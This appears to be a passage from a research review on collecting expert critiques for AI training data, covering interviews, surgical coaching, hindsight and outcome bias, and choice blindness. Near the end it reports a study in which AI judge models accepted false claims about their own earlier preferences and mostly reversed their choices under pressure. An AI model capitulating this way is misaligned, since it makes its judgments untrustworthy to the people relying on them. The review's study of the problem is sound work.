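A meta-analysis pooled controlled studies that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with training whose designers had found their content in other ways. The average effect was large, with a Hedges's g of 0.87. This statistic is the difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{CTA}} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

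Here $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups, and $J$ is a correction factor slightly below 1. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.87 means that the average trainee in the interview-based course scored higher than about 81% of those in the other course.

The benefit varied widely with the type of interview and the setting, and there were few controlled studies to pool. The "other ways" of designing the comparison courses could include anything from using a careful textbook to relying on one expert's unaided description, and designers who interview experts at length probably put more work into the rest of the course too. The average therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the interviews. It is also weak evidence of how much a model would gain, because the trainees were people, who can ask questions and practice.

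In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) tested interviews as a source of AI training data. Xu, an expert in narrative fiction, produced 20 pieces of reasoning in conversation with Zou and another 20 by writing alone. Three AI models rated all 40 on five qualities without being told which pieces came from conversations. For how natural the reasoning seemed, the conversations averaged 4.80 and the solo pieces 1.30. The conversations did not score significantly higher for completeness, the quality an interview should improve most, and the solo pieces contained more information for their length.

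The gap in naturalness may only show that the AI judges could tell speech from writing. With 20 samples of each kind, the test could have missed a modest gain in completeness. The two participants were also the two researchers and had a stake in the result.

### Memory, leading questions and time

People rebuild their memories when they tell a story, so an interview may make a decision sound more orderly than it was. Klein and MacGregor thought their experts remembered critical incidents well even after a year, because the events were vivid and the experts had thought about them and discussed them since. But retelling can also change a memory. The experts' approval of the finished accounts doesn't show that the accounts were accurate, since they would also approve an account that matched a mistaken memory. Knowing how a case ended can distort the story further.

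A recording gives the expert something more reliable than memory to work from. For *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021), researchers showed nine specialists video clips of heart bypass operations and asked about the thinking involved. With critiques of AI answers, it is even simpler to avoid relying on memory, because the answer is still available and the interview can take place minutes after the expert has read it.

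Choosing only memorable incidents also leaves out ordinary work. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anesthesia, therefore asked experts about everyday scenarios built from earlier observations. Developers could include some routine answers among the ones they ask experts about.

An interviewer's questions can suggest answers to the expert. "Were you worried about his weight?" is more likely to do this than "What were you looking for?" Klein and MacGregor tried to limit the effect by having commanders tell the whole story before asking them any probing questions. Developers could also test for it by asking experts what is wrong with a line that has no fault and recording how often they invent one, much as Riley and colleagues tested reviewers with false error marks.

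Zou and Xu estimate that an hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 pieces of training data, but it takes up two people's time. With senior doctors, it makes sense to save interviews for answers they disagree about or faults that only one of them noticed. If an interview question keeps producing useful answers, the developers can add it to the written form and stop asking it in person.

### AI interviewers and AI explanations

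Militello and colleagues asked in 1997 whether software could do part of the interviewer's job. AI models can now hold the conversation, but there is little evidence that they do it well. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) covers AI systems that interview people about the software they need. Earlier chatbots without a set structure tended to open with generic questions and often failed to bring out needs that people hadn't stated, so the researchers gave their system a structured store of interviewing experience. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a design for preserving energy specialists' knowledge through thinking aloud and structured interviews. Both settings are very different from a doctor explaining what is wrong with a note.

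Another option is to skip the interview and have a model work out the expert's reasoning from examples. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in math tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into a three-step guide to handling pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to describe how the experts think, based on 320 tutoring conversations that each included a novice's reply and an expert's.

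They then tested the guides on GPT-4o itself and on 456 people with no experience of tutoring math. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10.

| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guide | Novices' replies: points behind experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| From interviews with tutors | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| From GPT-4o, without examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| From GPT-4o, with 320 conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |

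The interview guide helped GPT-4o, but no more than a guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any expert's work. The guide from real conversations did best, mainly because the replies seemed more caring. It included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview guide listed encouragement as one of many options. The novices' replies were not significantly more useful with the conversation guide than with the interview guide.

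The test's design weakens the case against interviews. GPT-4o rated the experts' replies only about 0.04 points above replies it wrote without a guide, so its scores may not capture what makes an expert tutor good. The test also used a three-step summary of the interviews. Full interview answers might have done better, since GPT-4o's guide scored lower when it was forced into three steps.

A model could read a few hundred of the doctor's corrections and propose the rules she seems to follow, and she could then reject the wrong ones. This would take less of her time than an interview, but like a leading question, it could prompt her to agree with a sensible reason that had never crossed her mind. The dataset would then record the model's reason as hers.

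## Pointing and coaching compared with written feedback

An interview adds words to a critique, but some advice stays unclear no matter how many words it has. Suppose a surgeon watches a recording of a trainee removing a gallbladder and writes, "You were too deep. Stay in the plane." The plane is the thin layer of loose tissue between the gallbladder and the liver, where a surgeon can separate the two with little bleeding. The trainee knows the definition but can't find the layer on a screen full of wet, pink tissue. A coach standing next to her could point to it on the screen.

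Coaching might work better than written feedback because a coach can show the trainee exactly where to look, give advice while she can still act on it, or notice what she has misunderstood. Developers who collect expert judgments need to know how much each of these matters, because locations are far easier to record in a file than conversations.

### How pointing gives a word its meaning

In *Professional Vision*, Goodwin (1994) analyzed video from a field school for young archaeologists. A professor, Ann, was mapping the layers of earth on the side of a square pit while a student, Sue, measured points for her. Sue moved the tape measure to the wrong place, and Ann corrected her before she had read out a number. Ann then told her to measure "wherever there's a change in slope". Sue chose the wrong place again, so Ann reached in and pointed to a spot where the ground stopped being flat, then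 to several more.

Sue already knew what "change in slope" meant in general, but she was learning what counts as one in real dirt. For Goodwin, this trained way of seeing belongs to the whole profession, since archaeologists who have never met expect each other to find the same features in the ground. They also mark features so that others can see them. For example, when a wooden post has rotted away and left only a faint stain, an archaeologist outlines the stain with a trowel.

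Surgical terms depend on pointing in much the same way. Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues (2010), in *Can you see the cystic artery yet?*, followed every mention of one artery through a 35-minute gallbladder operation at a teaching hospital. Surgeons must find, close and cut this artery before they can remove the gallbladder. A medical student on the team could recite the textbook description of the area where it should be, but the artery can be small and isn't always there. The operating trainee and the senior surgeon, who had done at least 1,200 of these operations, used talk and gesture to agree on which strand of tissue was the artery, and had to do so again when doubts arose.

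A transcript of such teaching would lose much of the meaning. *Semantically Ambiguous Language in the Teaching Operating Room* reports 12.3 potentially ambiguous expressions per minute. The most common were words such as "this" and "there", at 3.1 per minute, followed by directions at 2.6. "Up", for example, could mean toward the top of the screen or toward the patient's head. The researchers counted 3,912 ambiguous expressions and linked 131 near misses to ambiguous language. Most of the other expressions probably caused no trouble because the listener could see what the surgeon meant.

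Pointing can also persuade people of something false or disputed. Goodwin's other example is the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. The prosecution treated the video of the beating as sufficient proof. The defense called a police sergeant, who pointed to King's body on the screen and described tiny movements, such as a slight rise of the buttocks, as the start of aggression. The jury acquitted the officers, although a federal jury later convicted two of them. An expert who marks a region of a video likewise records both a location and an interpretation. Developers can check the interpretation by giving a second expert the unmarked video.

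### Showing the problem while it is visible

Sometimes a trainee can see the problem only for a moment. Sanchez Svensson, Luff and Heath (2009), in *Embedding instruction in practice*, studied video of two operations at a London hospital. In one, a surgeon was widening a patient's airway, and the trainee could see inside only by looking down the surgeon's viewing instrument. Before starting, the surgeon had him look at a "little shelf" of tissue that was making it hard for the patient to breathe. Five minutes later, the surgeon had him look again and said the airway was "looking half reasonable".

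The trainee could understand that phrase because he had seen the airway before the treatment. He then used his fingers to show how wide the passage had become, which let the surgeon check the trainee's understanding. The surgeon answered with a similar gesture while describing how narrow it had been on an earlier occasion. This exchange combined location, timing and dialogue, as apprenticeship usually does, so watching it can't show how much each contributed.

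### Trials of surgical coaching

In *Comprehensive Surgical Coaching Enhances Surgical Skill in the Operating Room*, Bonrath and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 20 surgical trainees to coaching or ordinary training, and 18 finished. The coaches analyzed each trainee's performance, discussed it, gave feedback and demonstrated better technique. Raters who didn't know the trainees' groups then scored videos of each trainee's first and last operations.

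By the end, the median coached trainee made 10 technical errors, compared with 18 in the other group. Coached trainees scored 3.90 on a rating scale for the procedure, and the others scored 3.60. The coached trainees had received extra attention from experts, so the result could reflect more teaching as well as better teaching.

Later trials mostly point the same way. Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues (2025), in *Video Killed the Radio Star*, reviewed 15 randomized trials with 382 participants in total. In each trial, trainees received expert feedback on a video of their own performance, and in all but one they went through it with the coach. In the nine trials whose final scores the researchers could pool, coached trainees scored an average of 0.71 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). If scores follow a bell curve, the average coached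 trainee did better than about 76% of the comparison group.

The size of the advantage depended on what the comparison group received. It was 1.58 standard deviations over trainees with no specific feedback, but 0.58 over those with individual feedback without video. The advantage was not statistically significant over trainees with extra materials, such as lectures or training videos. These figures come from different trials with different tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

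Three of the trials come closer to separating the parts of coaching.

| Trainees and task | Coaching with video compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 residents, simulated bone repairs | Watching their own video alone, or no specific feedback | No difference |
| 71 medical students, stitching artificial skin | Watching their own video and an expert's alone | Coached students improved more, but not significantly |
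| 42 residents, simulated repair of a broken shin | A coaching session without video | Trainees with video improved more, but not significantly |

All three trials tested a single coaching session, and their groups were so small that a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. Still, the results suggest that neither the conversation nor the video reliably produces a large gain by itself.

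Anderson and colleagues list no comparison group that received individual written comments. A trial that compared video coaching with written comments would have met their criteria if it measured surgical skill, so such trials are probably rare, at least in surgery. The evidence for coaching therefore doesn't show that it works better than a careful written critique.

AI can also do some of the coaching. In *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance*, surgeons received AI-based coaching or taught themselves over a series of gallbladder operations. By the fifth operation, median overall scores were 40 with coaching and 38 without. The difference was larger for the "critical view of safety", the point at which the surgeon has cleared enough tissue to see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. Seven of the nine coached surgeons scored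 well on it, compared with one of the nine who taught themselves. Like many of the other trials, this one is limited because it compared coaching with no coaching.

### Trials of pointing on the screen

Experiments that add pointing to spoken instructions come closer to isolating the effect of showing location. Researchers at Heidelberg University Hospital developed a system that films the instructor's hand and projects it onto the trainee's screen. In *Telestration with augmented reality improves surgical performance through gaze guidance* (2023), Felinska, Fuchs and colleagues gave 40 medical students the same spoken instructions with and without the projected hand.

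With the hand, the students' eyes reached the target an average of 0.21 seconds after an instruction, compared with 2.04 seconds without it. Average errors on seven basic tasks fell from 1.94 to 0.18. Since the spoken instructions stayed the same, this is good evidence that knowing where to look matters. But the instructor could also use the hand to demonstrate a movement, which may account for some of the improvement.

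A pointing hand on the screen can help students do a task better without teaching them to do it unaided. Wild, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Telestration with augmented reality for visual presentation of intraoperative target structures*, tested the system on 60 beginners and found that it cut total training time by about 30%. But in one task, which was to draw an abstract figure, students who started with the projected hand did worse in the second round, when they had only spoken instructions. They had followed the hand without learning the proportions well enough to reproduce them.

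In *Telestration with augmented reality improves the performance* (Cizmic, Müller and colleagues, 2023), 40 students each removed ten gallbladders from pig livers. Students who could see the tutor's hand reached the critical view of safety in 79.5% of operations, compared with 41.4% for students who had only spoken guidance. The tutor was still helping both groups during the scored operations, and the study did not test them without help afterwards. This makes the result less relevant to training, because a trainee eventually has to operate without the hand, just as a task model will have to work without the expert's marks.

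A smaller American trial found much less benefit. Feng, McGowan and colleagues (2018), in *A virtual pointer to support the adoption of professional vision*, gave trainers a system for pointing and drawing on live video. The seven trainees made about as many errors and took about as long with it as without it, though they made fewer movements with their non-dominant hand. The trainers thought the trainees performed better with the pointer, but the trainees noticed no difference.

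Seven people are too few to rule out a benefit. Any benefit may also have been smaller because Feng and colleagues let trainers use ordinary hand gestures in both conditions, while the Heidelberg comparison groups had only spoken guidance. A better pointer can add little if trainers can already show trainees where to look by pointing at the screen with a finger.

### What a written record can keep

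The location a coach points to is the easiest part of coaching to keep in written feedback. An expert can quote or highlight the words she means in a text, or outline a region of a video and give the time. The surgeon's comment on the gallbladder operation might read: "At 14:32, the loose white layer inside the outline is the plane. You went below it into the liver, and it bled."

None of the trials above tested written comments of this kind, but some evidence suggests that a recorded location helps. Feng and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' surgical performance improved after they watched recordings that showed where an expert had looked. The trainees had to work out what the expert's gaze meant, which a written comment could explain. A model that processes the whole image may also benefit more or less than human trainees from being shown where to look.

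One outline may not be enough to teach a term like "plane". Ann pointed to several changes in slope because no single one would have shown Sue what they had in common. Experts could mark the same feature in several recordings, including some where it is hard to see.

Timing seems to matter less than one might expect. Most of the coaching in the review by Anderson and colleagues took place after the procedure, in some cases two weeks later, and trainees still improved. Video and timestamped written comments both make it possible to return to the moment when something went wrong. Coaching afterwards may even allow more teaching. *Evolution of the digital operating room* describes a 2017 comparison in which surgeons made 102.7 teaching points per hour while coaching over video and 63.0 in the operating room. But more points don't necessarily mean more learning, and none of these trials compared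 the same advice given live and afterwards, so correcting a movement while the trainee is making it could still have an advantage.

Dialogue is harder to replace, and there is little evidence on whether it needs replacing. In a 2017 trial by Abbott and colleagues, which Anderson and colleagues include in their review, 21 first-year surgical residents practiced tying knots through small incisions. The coached residents received an edited video of their own performance with a coach's recorded comments, but never met with the coach. They did significantly better than residents who had a general training video and access to practice equipment. Of the 15 trials, this one is the closest to a written comment attached to a recording. Because the other residents had no individual feedback, the trial can't show how much a conversation would have added.

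A single comment also leaves out what the learner did next. Ann learned that Sue hadn't understood "change in slope" only when Sue moved the tape to the wrong place. Seeing that mistake, she knew what to point at. Developers can keep some of this information by saving the learner's first attempt, the expert's correction, the second attempt and the expert's response. If the second attempt repeats the fault, the expert can see which part of the first comment was unclear and rewrite it.

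## Deciding what the critic may know about the outcome

An expert who reviews a recorded operation often knows how the patient did afterwards, and one who reads an old discharge note may know that the patient was back in hospital within two weeks. Knowing the outcome can help her find a fault she would otherwise have missed, but it can also make her judge the original decision more harshly than it deserved. Developers have some control over what she knows, because they choose what goes into the file she reads.

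### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Suppose the hospital sent out Note A, which pauses the patient's furosemide but doesn't specify who should restart it. Nine days later he is back, struggling to breathe. On the day he left, the doctor would have put the chance of this at 25%, but now she thinks anyone could have seen it was 60%. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once we know it happened.

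Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. The doctor shows it if she accepts that the chance was 25% but still marks the note lower than she would mark an identical note for a patient who stayed well. Telling her the real odds would correct the hindsight bias but not the outcome bias.

Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003) reports the best-known experiment on hindsight bias. Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. One group didn't learn the ending, and each of four other groups read that a different ending was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been. In one version, students who hadn't learned the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave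 it 57%. Across six versions, each of the 24 reported endings seemed more likely to the students who had read that it was true, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts students thought important. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won. A critic chooses which facts to mention, so the same effect could change what a critique discusses as well as its verdict.

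FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online catalog of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Both failed replications also tested for a link with symptoms of depression, so they may come from the same project.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the odds in order to isolate outcome bias. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides that a man with chest pain should have a bypass operation, which would add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students knew the risk in both cases. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those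 seven still showed the bias.

This finding has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. Most thought outcomes should count, but even the 44 who said they should not rated the decision higher after a success, 1.71 to 0.96. Many people apparently judge by results on principle, so developers who want experts to judge only the decision have to tell them so, although the instruction alone won't be enough.

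### How outcomes change expert judgments

Specialists show the effect too. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney had 112 practicing anesthesiologists review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers made a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

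Reviewers could also answer "impossible to judge", so some of the drop in approval may reflect uncertainty rather than blame. Because every patient had an injury, the study can't show what the reviewers would have thought without knowing the outcome.

In a Dutch experiment, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians, cases with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome. The doctors said whether the care was adequate and estimated the risk of a bad outcome.

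| Case and intended quality of care | Outcome shown | Doctors who called the care adequate | Average estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | None | 84% | 15% |
| | Good | 88% | 20% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32% |
| Trauma, below-average care | None | 31% | 32% |
| | Good | 43% | 32% |
| | Bad | 9% | 44% |
| Chest pain, poor care | None | 8% | 49% |
| | Good | 24% | 38% |
| | Bad | 5% | 62% |

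The higher risk estimates after a bad outcome are hindsight bias. The lower ratings of care look like outcome bias, though the higher risk estimates probably explain some of the drop, since the doctors didn't have fixed odds.

About as many doctors approved of good care with a bad outcome (44%) as of below-average care with a good outcome (43%), so luck erased a real difference in quality. A good outcome also raised approval of the poor care for chest pain from 8% to 24%. The outcome had no significant effect in a fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care.

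The study closest to critique writing is *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* by van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025). They asked 62 supervisors, nearly all family doctors, to score trainees' decisions and write down good and bad points. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The trainee's oversight is the same in both versions of the case, but the patient either recovers or turns out to have had the clot.

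Across six such cases, scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, and the Dutch pass mark is 6. Supervisors also wrote 31% more negative points after a bad outcome, while the number of positive points hardly changed. The extra criticism may well have been correct, because the trainee had overlooked something. Good outcomes may have led supervisors not to criticize the mistake.

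About 97% of the points concerned the trainee's reasoning, however the case ended, so developers can't find the affected critiques by searching for mentions of the outcome. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe earlier work by Zwaan and others, in which physicians found twice as many errors in the same diagnostic process when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

Outlining an abnormality on a scan teaches a learner where to look, but an expert who has seen the outline is no longer a good judge of how hard the abnormality was to find. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even jurors can see it, and they find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing it.

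### How much a bad outcome should count

Careless decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than careful ones, so a bad outcome is some evidence of carelessness. Baron and Hershey accept this when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. These results therefore don't prove that every reviewer who marks down a decision after a bad outcome is irrational. Lipshitz reports in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that Hershey and Baron later criticized other research in the field for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias.

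Bayes' rule shows how large a reasonable adjustment would be. Take a reviewer who reads the abdominal pain case without an outcome and is 84% sure that the care was adequate. Suppose that bad outcomes follow 13% of adequate care and 26% of inadequate care. The overall risk is then about 15%, which matches the Dutch doctors' estimate. If the reviewer now learns that the outcome was bad, the probability that the care was adequate becomes

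$$\frac{0.84 \times 0.13}{0.84 \times 0.13 + 0.16 \times 0.26} \approx 0.72$$

A bad outcome should lower her confidence by 12 points, from 84% to 72%, and a good outcome should raise it to 86%. Among the Dutch doctors, approval after a good outcome was 88%, close to the calculated 86%, but approval after a bad outcome was only 44%. A drop that large would make sense if inadequate care were nearly seven times as likely as adequate care to end badly, with bad outcomes after roughly 52% of inadequate care and 8% of adequate care.

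The comparison is rough, because the share of doctors who approve is different from one doctor's confidence. If many of them only barely leaned toward "adequate", a small and reasonable adjustment could have changed a lot of verdicts. The bypass experiment avoids this problem because the odds were known, so the rating shouldn't have moved at all.

People can also give outcomes too little weight. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's judgments of auditors with what Bayes' rule required, given each person's own prior beliefs. People gave a bad outcome too much weight when negligence was fairly unlikely and too little when it was fairly likely. Removing every effect of outcomes would therefore make some judgments worse.

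There is less reason to let a single outcome count when judging AI answers than when judging human decisions. The critic can usually read everything in the task model's prompt, so she can learn little from the outcome about what information the model had. She may still learn something about the world, for example that patients like this one deteriorate faster than she thought. But it takes many cases to establish such a pattern, and the pattern is a reason to change the advice for future patients.

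### Which safeguards work

Asking people to disregard the outcome does very little to reduce its effect on their judgment. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, knowing it still shifted their answers by an average of 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 points he found without that instruction.

Having critics explain themselves after they know the outcome doesn't reduce its effect on their scores either. In the study by van Sassen and colleagues, supervisors scored each trainee, wrote feedback and then scored the trainee again. The gap in scores between good and bad outcomes stayed the same.

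Experience does not reliably protect critics from being swayed by the outcome. In *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality*, Duh and Lin (2010) found that Taiwanese judges rated an audit lower when they knew the outcome, but experienced judges were less affected. Plaum and colleagues found no such benefit among doctors.

#### Withholding the outcome

Withholding the outcome from the critic has the best support. When the Dutch doctors weren't told the outcome, their approval rates followed the intended quality of care, at 84%, 31% and 8% for the three cases in the table.

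Keeping the outcome hidden is difficult. A blood test dated after the patient went home reveals it, as does a folder named "complaints". Even if the file contains no such clues, experts may assume that nobody would ask them to review a case that went well. Developers can remove everything dated after the decision, mix in cases with good outcomes and tell the experts that they have done so. They can also ask each expert at the end to guess what happened. If the guesses are right much more often than the information available at the time of the decision would allow, something in the file is revealing the outcome.

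#### Writing before and after disclosure

Some faults become apparent only from what happened later, so never showing the expert the outcome can waste information. A compromise is to have her submit a critique, then show her the outcome and let her add a second critique without changing the first.

The first critique has to be in writing because the critic's memory of it isn't reliable. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they were later asked to recall their predictions, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

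It is less clear that writing first makes people judge more fairly afterwards. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Rubin quotes, tested whether researchers who register their plans before a study show less hindsight bias about its results. They found no support for this, and concluded that the field had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. If there was little bias to reduce, their study couldn't have shown much protection. Either way, the two-step procedure preserves a judgment that the outcome could not have influenced.

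#### Asking for other outcomes

Critics who know the outcome can describe how else the case might have ended, and what in the record pointed to that ending. Fischhoff suggests that people quickly fit an outcome into what else they know about a case and then struggle to imagine a different one. Describing another ending might counteract this, but none of the experiments above tested it. The nearest evidence is a 2016 study by Sezer and others, cited by Aiyer and colleagues, in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias.

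A stricter version has the critic reconstruct the situation before judging it. *Beyond Individual Fault*, a framework for legal liability in childbirth, proposes that reviewers first establish what information was available, how detectable the problem was and what the reasonable alternatives were, and only then consider whether anyone was at fault. This would suit critiques of old medical records, where the expert often can't avoid knowing the outcome, but its effect on bias still needs testing.

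### When the critic should know

Critics who know more about the outcome can write better corrections. If the doctor learns why the patient came back, she may find that a visiting nurse noticed his weight rising on day four and didn't know whom to call. She can then add that the note should name someone to call, which she might never have thought of on first reading. But she is now a poor judge of how serious the omission looked on the day he left.

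The task model writes its answer without knowing the outcome, so it can't learn to predict the part that depends on chance. If critics praise an answer when the patient recovers and condemn the same answer when he doesn't, the difference between their critiques is noise. With enough cases of both kinds, the noise averages out. But as Plaum and colleagues point out, people tend to investigate cases that ended badly. A model trained mostly on critiques of those cases could learn to order a scan for every breathless patient.

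A critic who knows the right answer, rather than what happened next, can find the faulty step without being misled by luck, because a wrong sum is wrong however things turn out. Zeng and colleagues gave their expert model reference solutions to provide this kind of advantage. Hindsight bias can still make the mistake look more obvious than it was, much as a chess commentator who knows who won may find the losing move easy to spot. The critic's correction is therefore safer to use than any remark about how careless the mistake was.

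Showing critics the likely consequences can also improve training when the aim is advice that works. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw simulated future outcomes before they rated an AI consultant's advice. Training on these ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate reactions, probably because advice can sound good and still serve people badly. Developers can also run a simulation many times, so the critic sees a range of outcomes instead of the single lucky or unlucky result of a real case.

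| Purpose of the judgment | What the critic should know |
|---|---|
| Scoring or comparing decisions made under uncertainty | Only what was available at the time |
| Correcting mathematics, code or factual claims | The right answer, if there is one |
| Finding faults that experts usually miss | Nothing about the outcome at first, then the outcome before a second critique |
| Learning whether a kind of advice works | Outcomes of many similar cases, good and bad |

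One expert can serve several of these purposes if developers collect her judgments in the right order. Van Sassen and colleagues recommend separating the score from the written feedback. Developers can go further by collecting the score before they reveal the outcome and collecting the final correction afterwards. They should also record in each entry what the critic knew when she wrote her critique, because the text usually won't show it.

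## Asking for reasons without changing the choice

Even an expert who knows nothing about the outcome may write down a reason that had little to do with her choice. She may also choose differently because she knows she will have to explain herself. Psychologists have studied the first problem by secretly changing what people see, and the second by asking only some people for reasons.

### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

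*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passersby said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it.

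In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his looks, accent and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But those traits were essentially the same in both versions, so the dislike must have come first. An expert who dislikes an answer as a whole could similarly find fault with its tone.

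Nisbett and Wilson think people who explain a choice usually name a plausible cause instead of remembering the real one. Such explanations can still be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A missing plan for restarting a heart drug is both, so the doctor's reason for preferring Note B has a good chance of being true. Nisbett and Wilson also admit they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misjudge their reasons in everyday life.

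### Secretly swapping the choice

The stocking survey shows that position influenced the group, but not which people it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

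Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers included swaps that participants reported afterwards. Their explanations were as confident and detailed as those for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others fit the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in hand was solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice "choice blindness". Shoppers in *Magic at the marketplace* (2010) noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas they had just tasted or smelled.

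But people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between color photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at once. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified most of the swaps they had let pass, bringing the total to 92%. Their pupils had widened at swaps they didn't report, a sign of surprise. Nine of the ten people who reported nothing during the experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

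When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, the total fell to 72%, so some swaps probably do go unnoticed. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered people's ratings of faces, and participants missed about 41% of the changes. When the researchers then asked for the original rating, participants gave the altered one in only 3% of trials.

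If an expert notices a mix-up but explains the wrong choice anyway, she adds a false reason to the dataset. To prevent this, she only needs an easy way to report the mix-up.

### Swaps between AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether crowdworkers would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers, the kind of work used to train chatbots. On four pairs per worker, the page that asked for a reason showed the rejected answer as if the worker had chosen it, and the other answer was no longer on the screen. Workers reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 workers reported none.

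In one case, a user had asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The worker chose an answer about the planet Venus, but the next page showed a different answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The worker praised this second answer as "specific and accurate".

| What the worker wrote after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| A report that this was the wrong answer | 9% |
| A reason that fit the original choice | 34.5% |
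| A reason that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| A generic reason, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Among the 182 undetected swaps, about 23% of the reasons clearly drew on the rejected answer, 38% still described the one the worker had chosen, and 39% were too vague to match to either. AI models sorted the reasons, with a manual check, so the exact split is uncertain. Fluent reasons for a rejected answer were still much less common than readers might assume from the 91% figure. Developers can find vague reasons like these without deceiving workers.

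Many of the workers' preferences were probably weak, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who only slightly prefers one answer has little reason to object to the other.

Wu presents the result as a threat to preference data, but each worker chose before the swap, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many choices are wrong. The experiment does show that a fluent reason is poor evidence that the worker chose carefully.

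Wu also tested 15 AI models as judges by falsely telling each one, without pressure, that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models could still read their earlier reasons in this test. When Wu had them give only a choice at first, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still detected the error almost every time. Pressure worked much better than the false claim. When Wu said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Newer models may resist better.

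#### Whether expertise helps

Wu's workers were not domain experts, and choice blindness research seems to have rarely studied professionals judging work in their own field. The nearest evidence is McLaughlin and Somerville's *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013). They had 98 people, many of them students, build pension portfolios, and then replaced one fund each person had picked. Participants noticed between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps, depending on how detections were counted.

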